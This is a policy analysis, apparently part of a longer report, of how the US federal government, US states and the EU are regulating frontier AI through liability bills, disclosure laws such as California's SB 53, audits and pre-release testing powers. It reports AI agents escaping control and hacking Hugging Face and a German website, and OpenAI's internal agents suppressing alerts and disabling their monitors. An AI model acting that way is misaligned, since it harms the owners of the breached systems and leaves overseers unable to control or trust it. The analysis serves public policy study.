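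The Force adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) reports that the Force will examine what the government could do with its existing powers. The members commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, whose council David Sacks co-chairs. Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) reports that the members discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting, but the leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate late incident reports. Michael is building a system for these reports.

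The Force had produced little else by early December. On 12 November its members discussed how to get infrastructure operators to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. On 3 December they agreed deadlines with the six companies that had signed the White House Accord, a voluntary safety pledge, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and have minimum internal standards by 31 January. None of these steps lets the government stop a model.

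*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may also let the leading companies set up their own organisation to write safety and security standards. Anyone who opposes licensing because large firms would capture the regulator should worry about this too. If customers or courts came to expect every developer to follow the standards, newcomers would have to obey rules written by their competitors.

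The Justice Department is responsible for enforcement. On 5 November it announced a Super Intelligence Task Force, which Attorney General Todd Blanche had created in a memo of 13 October. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the task force will coordinate criminal and civil cases, including those against foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters who misuse AI, and recommend which to pursue first. It absorbs an earlier task force that challenged state AI laws, and will also advise on legislation to promote innovation "without burdensome regulation".

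If the task force asks, prosecutors are to notify it when they want to open an investigation involving AI and before they bring charges or settle. Bracewell, a law firm that advises companies, expects this to slow investigations and notes that it gives a company's lawyers another place to argue their case. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reports that under the memo the process should not cause delay and that prosecutors can skip it in an emergency. Even so, the same office will both coordinate prosecutions and advise on how to help the industry grow, a mixture of duties similar to the one that damaged the Atomic Energy Commission's credibility.

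### Prosecutions and lawsuits

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, already covers a person who uses AI to break into someone's computer, but it is harder to apply when an AI agent does so on its own.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, tried to fill this gap with the AI Agent Accountability Act, announced on 1 October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would apply the anti-hacking law to anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes damage by hacking. A developer would face criminal and civil liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and failed to add reasonable safeguards. The US and state attorneys general could sue to stop offenders.

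Hawley compares AI companies to other manufacturers and sums up his principle as "if you break it, you pay for it" (MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*). He also opposes giving them an antitrust exemption or letting them write their own rules. This puts him at odds with much of his party and with the White House (Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026).

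The bill would let developers build without permission. But after damage occurred, a jury deciding whether safeguards were reasonable would have to consider much the same questions as a licensing official, such as what the company knew and how well it tested. Developers of open-weight models could be especially vulnerable, because a court might decide that safeguards any user can remove were never reasonable. A cautious developer would then keep its weights private. It is uncertain whether courts would read the bill this way.

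Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the CLAIM Act on 7 October. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*), and it was still a draft that day (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). A third party could be, for example, a hospital that never bought the model. Trahan doesn't seem to think lawsuits are enough, since she had already worked with a Republican, Jay Obernolte, on a bill directing the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests models, to develop voluntary standards for frontier AI. *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public* (Schonander and MacCarthy, 2026), which describes that bill, points out that people are already suing AI companies for defamation and wrongful death under existing law. It still calls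 for separate legislation on catastrophic risks.

Contracts can shift the cost from AI providers to their customers. The law firm Dickinson Wright reports in *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) that a large AI provider's terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. A hospital that ran the provider's agent might therefore have to pay for the agent's mistakes. Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026 would make terms that unreasonably limit liability unenforceable, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). It would also allow some claims without proof of carelessness. Congress's term ends on 3 January 2027, and any of these proposals it hasn't passed by then will have to start again.

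All these proposals depend on victims learning whose model attacked them. In 2026, AI companies often disclosed break-ins by their agents weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. A system that relies on lawsuits therefore probably also needs compulsory incident reports.

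### Duties for operators and early access for defenders

A government can also require the targets to protect themselves. The British government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in Parliament in November 2025 to strengthen rules from 2018 for essential services such as energy, water, transport and health care. As introduced, the bill would extend the rules to data centres and to medium-sized and large firms that run other organisations' computer systems. Small hospitals and clinics often depend on such firms. Banks have their own regulators and rules. Organisations would have to report a serious incident within 24 hours and send a fuller account within 72. The largest fines would be £17 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. The duties would apply whether or not the attacker used AI, so nobody would have to decide which models were dangerous.

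The United States relies more on voluntary cooperation. A 2015 law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, gives companies legal protection when they monitor their networks for attacks, and helps companies and the government exchange warnings. When the Super Intelligence Force met in November 2026, the law was due to expire the following month. If Congress let it lapse, companies would have more reason to keep quiet about attacks, which the Force wants them to disclose.

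Early access means giving defenders a new model before other people can use it, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Kapoor and Narayanan call such efforts important but insufficient. Early access also depends on the developer delaying wider release. A responsible company may choose to do this, but if another company won't, the state can force a delay only by using the kind of power that opponents of control don't want it to have. Kapoor and Narayanan are less rigid about this than some of their allies, and thought voluntary testing before release, if done well, could give defenders time to prepare.

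### A small hospital and an attacker abroad

A model might be able to find a serious flaw in a program used by both a large bank and a small hospital. Suppose the bank would need 10 days with the model to find and repair the flaw, while the hospital would need 200 because it has one technician and can't switch off its systems whenever it likes. If attackers got the model on the same day as everyone else, the bank would be exposed for up to 10 days and the hospital for up to 200.

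If defenders get the model 90 days early, the bank is safe before attackers have it, but the hospital, which needs 200 days for repairs, is still exposed for 110 days. If the state instead delays the model by 90 days for everyone, including defenders, both are exposed for as long as they would be without the delay, unless they use the time to improve their defences in some other way. If an outside team cuts the hospital's repair time to 60 days, 90 days of early access is enough.

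These numbers are invented, but the example supports part of each side's argument. Opponents of control are right that a delay does little good if it applies to defenders too, but supporters are right that the hospital needs the delay until someone pays for faster repairs. A legal duty to make repairs wouldn't give the hospital a second technician, and a fine would leave it with less money to hire one. The state would have to provide the money or the staff, or make someone else do so.

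If the attacker lives in a country that won't extradite him, or works for its government, American prosecutors can charge him but probably can't arrest him. If he used an American company's model and the hospital could prove it, the hospital could sue the company, and the threat of such lawsuits might lead to better safeguards. If he used an open-weight model from a foreign company, the hospital may have nobody it can sue successfully.

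Supporters of control would keep the model from an attacker the state can't deter, but this would work only while he depended on a model within the state's reach. An American licence wouldn't stop him from using a foreign model that was good enough to find the flaw, and the hospital could then protect itself only by repairing the flaw first.

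## Disclosure and outside audit

Under a disclosure law, a developer may build and release any model it likes, but it must publish how it handles the worst risks, report serious incidents to the government and leave its employees free to warn about dangers. Some of these laws also require outside audits. By early December 2026, California and the European Union had such rules in force, and New York's were due to start on 1 January 2027. Illinois had passed a law that also requires yearly audits from 2028. Congress had passed nothing comparable, though some members wanted to override the state laws.

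### California's law

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) is the model for the other state laws. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026.

California's law applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), all of these developers must publish reports on new models, tell the state about serious incidents and give employees a way to raise concerns. Those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before must also publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and review it at least once a year.

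Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. They can propose a different reasonable schedule, according to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025). This duty covers some of the period before a model's release.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct by the model, such as giving expert-level help with a biological or other unconventional weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A cyberattack in which a hacker closely directed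 the model would probably fall outside that last category, however much damage it did. The law therefore covers loss of control better than misuse by computer criminals.

Under SB 53, the company decides how much risk it will accept and which tests to run. It breaks the law if it publishes no framework, fails to follow the one it published, or makes a materially false statement about it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). The law gives officials no power to keep a dangerous model off the market.

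Developers have 15 days to report what the law calls a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Reportable incidents include harm caused when a catastrophic risk materializes, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model also count, but only if someone is killed or injured.

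Legislators added that last condition by amendment. A California Assembly analysis lists it among several changes that narrowed the bill, including one that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The condition is hard to defend for stolen weights, because copying a model injures nobody at the time. By the time the thief uses the model to injure someone, it is too late for the state to warn anyone.

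Another amendment removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised the late changes for narrowing who could qualify. Developers often have outsiders test a model before release, so some of the people most likely to notice a problem may lack protection. Employees who qualify can sue over retaliation and recover their lawyers' fees if they win.

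### The other laws, and a pledge without penalties

The table shows the main rules as they stood in early December 2026.

| Rules | Who is covered | Main duties | Largest penalty | Limits on officials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a framework and a report on each new model; report incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | Cannot block or withdraw a model |
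| New York, RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish a framework and model reports; report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Cannot block or withdraw a model |
| Illinois, SB 315, signed 6 July 2026 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with audits for large developers | Publish a framework and model reports; report incidents; undergo a yearly independent audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Cannot block or withdraw a model |
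| EU AI Act, enforceable by the European Commission since 2 August 2026 | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | Test models, reduce systemic risks, protect the weights; report serious incidents without undue delay | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Cannot require approval before every release |
| White House Accord, signed 29 September 2026 | Six companies that signed | Hire an outside auditor, set internal controls, form a board committee | None | Cannot compel a signatory to comply |

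Each of the three state laws covers any developer whose models are available to people in that state, wherever the developer is based, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. Only a handful of models had passed 10²⁶ FLOP when the article appeared, but it cites a projection of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill as one of the country's strongest frontier safety laws. On the day the Illinois House passed it, the company also published a governance framework designed to satisfy all three states. OpenAI had a commercial reason to be pleased, because three similar laws cost less to comply with than fifty different ones. Other states have begun to consider similar bills. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, names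 Michigan and Massachusetts and describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks.

The penalties in the state laws are small for large developers. For a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.005 per cent of that revenue, while the European maximum would be about $600 million. A state could sue over several violations at once, and a company might fear the publicity of a lawsuit more than the fine, but the fine alone would hardly deter a developer that wanted to conceal something expensive.

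The EU's AI Act imposes similar duties but gives officials much more power to enforce them. The European Commission can ask a developer for documents and, if these are insufficient, evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. For that evaluation, it can demand access to the model, including its source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it from the European market. Companies can still release a model without prior approval, but the Commission's power to have it removed from the market comes close to a power to ban it.

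The Act requires reports of serious incidents "without undue delay". A code of practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply, gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be.

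The Commission's enforcement powers were only four months old in early December 2026, too new to have produced a long record of cases. Before it fines a company, it has to send the company its preliminary findings and hear the reply. It also has to find staff who can evaluate a frontier model, since the power to inspect source code is of little use without people who understand the code.

The White House Accord has the advantage of speed. Outside auditors are due by 31 December 2026 and minimum standards by 31 January 2027. CNA lists further promises that the signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) made on 3 December. By the end of the year, each company is to have its own safety monitoring team and announce how it will build internal controls, including checks that models don't get into computer systems in unexpected ways. The companies also "will aim" to have an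 independent board committee meet by 31 January to review how well they have kept to the Accord.

If the signatories keep to these dates, their auditors will start a year before Illinois requires audits. But the Accord sets no penalty for a signatory that hires a weak auditor or none, and developers that didn't sign have made no commitment. It is also unclear how outsiders would learn whether the standards a company adopted were any good. The pledge could still have some legal force, because a company that falsely claimed to have kept it might be sued for deceiving the public. California has already brought a case partly on that theory.

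### What the state learned in the first year

Supporters of disclosure think the state should learn more before it restricts anything. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators may lock in bad rules if they act early and leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. The report presents SB 53 as a way to resolve this. Because companies know most about their own models, the law lets them design their precautions but makes them disclose the evidence, and officials check their claims. The phrase "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which shaped the law.

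A similar argument appears in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets. The paper calls mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* also preferred SB 53 to the vetoed bill, but warned that the law's value would depend on how the state carried it out.

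Several contributors to the Carnegie report have since taken jobs with organisations that have a direct interest in the law. One writer now works for the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who served on the advisory group, has joined OpenAI. They moved after finishing their work on the report, but their new jobs are relevant when reading their case for a law that both companies can accept.

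The argument for disclosure is sound if the reports arrive in time and contain the right information. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses because they would learn too little, too late, from crashes alone. SB 53 mostly requires reports of incidents that have already caused harm, and events in its first year severely tested that choice.

According to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, the state said that the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. Nobody had died or been injured. The law also didn't cover intrusions by Anthropic and Meta models that were disclosed later, or a May incident in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. The public learned of the German case from Reuters, and of the Hugging Face attack from OpenAI and Hugging Face. Newsom's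 spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Wiener thought the governor should have signed the earlier bill.

A later discovery looks more like something SB 53 covers. In October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable the software that monitored them, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If those agents deceived the company in a way that materially raised the risk of a catastrophe, OpenAI had to tell the state. Outsiders can't easily check whether it did. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) says the incident reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, although officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies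 and the federal government. The state's first yearly summary, with the companies' names removed, isn't due until 2027.

There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. A report might reveal an unfixed software flaw, and companies may be franker if their rivals can't read what they write. But a hospital that uses the same software as the victim of an attack gets no warning from a report that stays in a state office, and a yearly total won't help it much.

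Publication has gone better than reporting, at least in that anyone can read the safety frameworks and quote them back to the companies. The gain is smaller than it looks, because leading developers had already published frameworks voluntarily before SB 53 required it, though the law did add a duty to follow them.

The most prominent legal action of the year relied on other laws. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena, which he described as part of a broader inquiry into the company's security risks (California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). He sued the company on 16 November. His office said that OpenAI had created a public nuisance and misled the public about its safeguards, in breach of the state's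 law on unfair competition. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up profits it made from them. The court hasn't yet ruled on the allegations.

OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory had found, and that it had published detailed technical and independent reports on the attack. But Bonta's complaint describes the company's response to his subpoenas as little more than a "smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, which relayed CyberScoop's reporting. He also says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but hasn't answered his detailed questions about those cases. If he is right, the state's attorney general still lacked basic facts about the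 country's best-known AI incident after a year of compulsory disclosure.

California has its own financial reasons to be lenient with AI companies. The AI industry brought the state $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, and half of that went to or was linked with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The money helped turn a budget deficit of several billion dollars into a surplus. Bonta sued OpenAI anyway, which is some evidence that the state can act against its financial interest, but he is an elected official and the attack had made OpenAI unpopular.

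The state did react quickly. On 18 September Newsom ordered officials to gather experts and propose stronger laws within two months, including a definition of reportable incidents that covers loss of control (Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026)). OpenAI also asked the state to require monitoring of models during training and testing for behaviour that could breach another organisation's systems (Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The experts' recommendations, which Newsom released on 18 November, would expand incident reporting and let the state order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency.

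The legislators' case for amending SB 53 rests largely on incidents that SB 53 didn't require anyone to report. The Carnegie paper itself says that California must ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents. The cheapest fix would be to require companies to report promptly any theft of model weights and any unauthorised access by a model to someone else's system, whether or not anyone is hurt. This would add little to an honest company's costs, since it has to investigate such events anyway.

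### What an auditor can find out

SB 53 relies heavily on what companies report about themselves. Wiener's vetoed bill would have required outside auditors, and in February 2026 he predicted that the requirement might return under California's next governor (Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026)). Illinois has already enacted a law that requires an independent auditor to check each year whether a large developer is complying with it, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes detailed rules on auditors' competence, their conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports.

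Two California laws enacted in 2026 deal mainly with who may audit AI and how. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, private bodies that can assess AI models for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to put both laws into effect sooner. California had not yet required frontier developers to hire an auditor when Newsom's experts proposed independent testing and verification at every stage from training to deployment.

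Suppose a developer's framework says that outside testers will spend at least 200 hours (an invented figure) checking each model for dangerous hacking skills before release. An auditor can look at the testers' timesheets, confirm that they tested the same model the company released, and find out whether a manager overruled them. These checks are useful, and a company that expects them will probably keep better records.

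An auditor can check whether a developer kept a promise to test its model for 200 hours, but not whether 200 hours is enough, because nobody has established how much testing a model needs. A developer that promises 20 hours and delivers 20 passes, while one that promises 200 and delivers 190 fails, even though it tested its model far more thoroughly. Such audits can therefore reward companies for promising less. A developer's framework could also let it relax its precautions when a competitor does, as OpenAI's 2025 framework did, so it could lower its standards without breaking its word.

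Newsom's experts would deal with this by having the state set mandatory baseline standards for all AI companies, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). That would make an audit mean more, but officials would have to decide what counts as safe before they have the evidence, a decision that disclosure was supposed to postpone. They could start with what engineers understand best, such as guarding weights and isolating test systems, and leave the measurement of dangerous abilities until later.

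Payment can also bias an audit, because an auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason to please it. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides good evidence of how much this can matter. Factories there had to commission yearly pollution audits and paid the auditors themselves. In a study published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues arranged for some factories to receive a randomly assigned auditor, paid at a fixed rate from a central fund, and for other inspectors to repeat some of the measurements. The randomly assigned auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited reduced their emissions.

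A state could copy most of that arrangement for AI by charging every large developer a fee, pooling the money and assigning the auditors itself. Rules on conflicts of interest are a weaker remedy. They can exclude an auditor who owns shares in the developer or sells it other services, but not one who hopes to be hired again next year. Because there are only a few large developers to audit, losing one client could cost a specialised firm much of its income.

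Measurements of AI models would be harder to repeat than those in Gujarat, where an inspector could put a second instrument in the same chimney and compare the readings. Two competent teams can test the same model and honestly disagree about how dangerous it is. Assigning auditors at random would still help with the parts of an audit that have a right answer, but not with questions that experts don't know how to answer.

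Annual audits can also lag behind the industry. If a developer releases a new model every four months, two of the three models an auditor examines may be out of date by the time the report appears. In his September order, Newsom considered placing a verification organisation inside each frontier laboratory, where its staff could see problems as they arose. These auditors would depend on the company for access every day, so it would be even more important that someone other than the company appoints and pays them.

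Audits are most useful for checking claims about what a company does. Bonta's office says OpenAI assured the public that it tested its experimental models under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI disputes the office's account of its conduct. An independent auditor with access to the logs could have checked OpenAI's assurance before July without an agreed measure of how dangerous the models were.

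## Testing before release, with a government power to stop a model

In 2028, an auditor in Illinois could find that a developer skipped its own safety tests, and the developer could still release the model immediately. Some people consider this too weak but think requiring a licence would be too strict. They want an independent party to examine a model before release, and an official or a judge to have the power to block the release. Under this approach, the company may release the model unless the state can justify stopping it.

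This policy requires both a test and a power to act on the result, which American politicians have so far put in separate measures. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 lets officials test models but gives them no power to stop one. The main bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would let the Commerce Secretary stop a model, but its sponsors' summary includes no mandatory waiting period for officials to test the model.

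### The order of 2 June 2026

Some administration officials had compared their planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. A draft from May would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump was due to sign a version on 21 May but put it off, saying he disliked "certain aspects". He reportedly did so after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders, according to Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026). The version he signed on 2 June allows 30 days.

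In that order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified set of tests, or benchmark, of a model's skill at cyberattacks and related work. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's own, decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Because the benchmark measures only cyber capability, a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside the order.

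A participating developer first asks the government whether a model it is working on is covered. If the model is covered, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". This period is counted back from the partners' access, although news reports often describe it as 30 days before public release. If a developer planned to give a model to a group of banks on 1 March, officials could have it from 30 January. The order doesn't set a minimum time between the banks' access and public release.

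The developer and the government also choose the early users together. This could help the small hospital that needs months to repair its systems, because Trump told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

All of this is voluntary. Under another clause, nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Officials keep any powers Congress has given them in other laws, and ten days after the order the government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order "voluntary in form" but notes how much machinery it creates. If Congress later made participation compulsory, officials would already have the tests and the people to run them.

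### A framework nobody outside can read

The agencies finished their framework by the beginning of August. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that a White House official confirmed this but gave no details. A month later the administration still hadn't published it. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review or even disclose that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had submitted Astra and that the process was "productive". His statement doesn't show what the testers found or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

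The secrecy favours companies that already know the rules. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the firms that have read the framework are large and that the government largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A small developer might have to ask the NSA to learn that its model was covered, while a large one could plan for the tests from the start. A coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework.

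De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that security reviews of models before release are reasonable in principle. She objects that officials have worked without published criteria or deadlines, and that companies probably cooperate because resisting would be worse for them. She points out that export rules have long combined public thresholds with secret methods. For example, the government published the encryption strength at which a product became controlled, but not how it assessed the product. For AI, it could publish a threshold of compute or capability that triggers a review and keep the test questions classified. This seems right, because a developer that had seen the tests could train a model to pass them, but knowing whether a model must be tested gives no such advantage.

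### CAISI's agreements

The Commerce Department has been testing models by agreement for longer. In August 2024 its AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration renamed CAISI the following year, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their major new models before and after release. Later that year the institute and its British counterpart, now UK AISI, tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release.

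Such tests can lead to repairs without anyone threatening a ban. OpenAI reported in 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on its user's behalf. An attacker might have used them to take control of what the agent could reach. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. In this case, both the company and the testers wanted the flaws fixed. The agreements would be less reliable if fixing a problem required delaying a profitable release, because CAISI can't order a delay.

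CAISI has only a small role in the June order. The NSA's director designates the models, and the Commerce Department is one of several bodies that the responsible agencies must consult. This is still a larger role than in the May draft, and BGR Group notes that the Commerce Secretary's part was added late. In October CAISI, by then called CAISSI to fit Trump's preference for "super intelligence", joined the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency in publishing ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that these include shutting down unwanted behaviour, confirming containment before agents resume work, and telling the government.

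### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is the most detailed proposal to give the government the power to stop a model. Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan and four other representatives from both parties introduced it on 23 July 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed the bill as pending before two House committees, with no further action by 9 September.

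The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of any model above 10²⁶ FLOP that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines catastrophic risk using the same figures as California's SB 53 (over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident), but it covers more kinds of misuse. These include help with a cyber weapon, so the bill would still apply if a hacker closely directed the model.

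The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this covers a risk that exists now even if the disaster is years away. A court might read "imminent" more narrowly, since otherwise the word would add almost nothing.

The Secretary would normally begin with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. The developer would first get a warning and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explained in writing why there was no time. If the Secretary served an order on 1 March, it would take effect that day, and the developer would have until 11 March to ask for a hearing. The department would have to hold the hearing and decide within 30 days, by 10 April at the latest. The order would expire by 15 April unless a final order replaced it first.

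At the hearing, the department must show "adequate evidence" for its order. The bill doesn't define the phrase, but federal contracting rules use it to mean information that supports a reasonable belief, which is a fairly low standard. The Secretary may also choose the hearing officer. To issue a final order, the Secretary must make a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The order lasts up to 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at the time.

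Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one had replaced it, except to hear a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional. A developer could therefore lose the use of a model for more than six weeks and, if the Secretary then let the order lapse, never get a court to consider whether the evidence was good enough. Once there was a final order, the developer could sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and appeal if it lost. To have the order overturned, the developer would have to show that it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

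The Secretary could order a model shut down completely, or could instead bar certain customers, forbid certain uses or require a safeguard. The order would also apply to modified versions of the model and to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, so the developer couldn't avoid the order by copying the model's abilities into a new one. Anyone bound by the order who broke it could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful violation could lead to ten years in prison.

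Much of the evidence would come from independent verification organisations, which are private evaluators licensed by the Commerce Department. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the largest developers would have to hire one and give it access to their records at any time. An evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary. Evaluators would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but the definition that allows an emergency order doesn't mention benefits. The Secretary could therefore suspend a model that an evaluator had found acceptable.

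The bill is weaker on who would do the work, as *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues. It gives most of the rule-making to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to write three sets of regulations. The sponsors' summary includes no budget for this. An earlier and wider bill, the Great American AI Act, would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI and put it in charge of the evaluators, according to the think tank LawAI.

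### Anthropic's draft and other proposals

In October 2026 Anthropic gave members of Congress its own draft bill. Politico obtained the draft, and CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* summarised Politico's report. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend a model. The judge could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above the FRONTIER Act's thresholds. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. As in the FRONTIER Act, evaluators would have 72 hours to report such a risk. On 5 November, the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) still described the bill as an early, private draft.

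The draft follows a policy paper that left more choices open. The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), published in June, argued that there should ultimately be a way to block or deter the release of models that pose significant catastrophic risks, and gave legislators a list of options. One would let an agency forbid a developer to release further models until the developer had completed and published the required evaluations. Another would let the agency act only on specified violations, not on its own assessment of risk. That would make it hard for officials to invent a danger, but also to act on one that the evaluators had missed.

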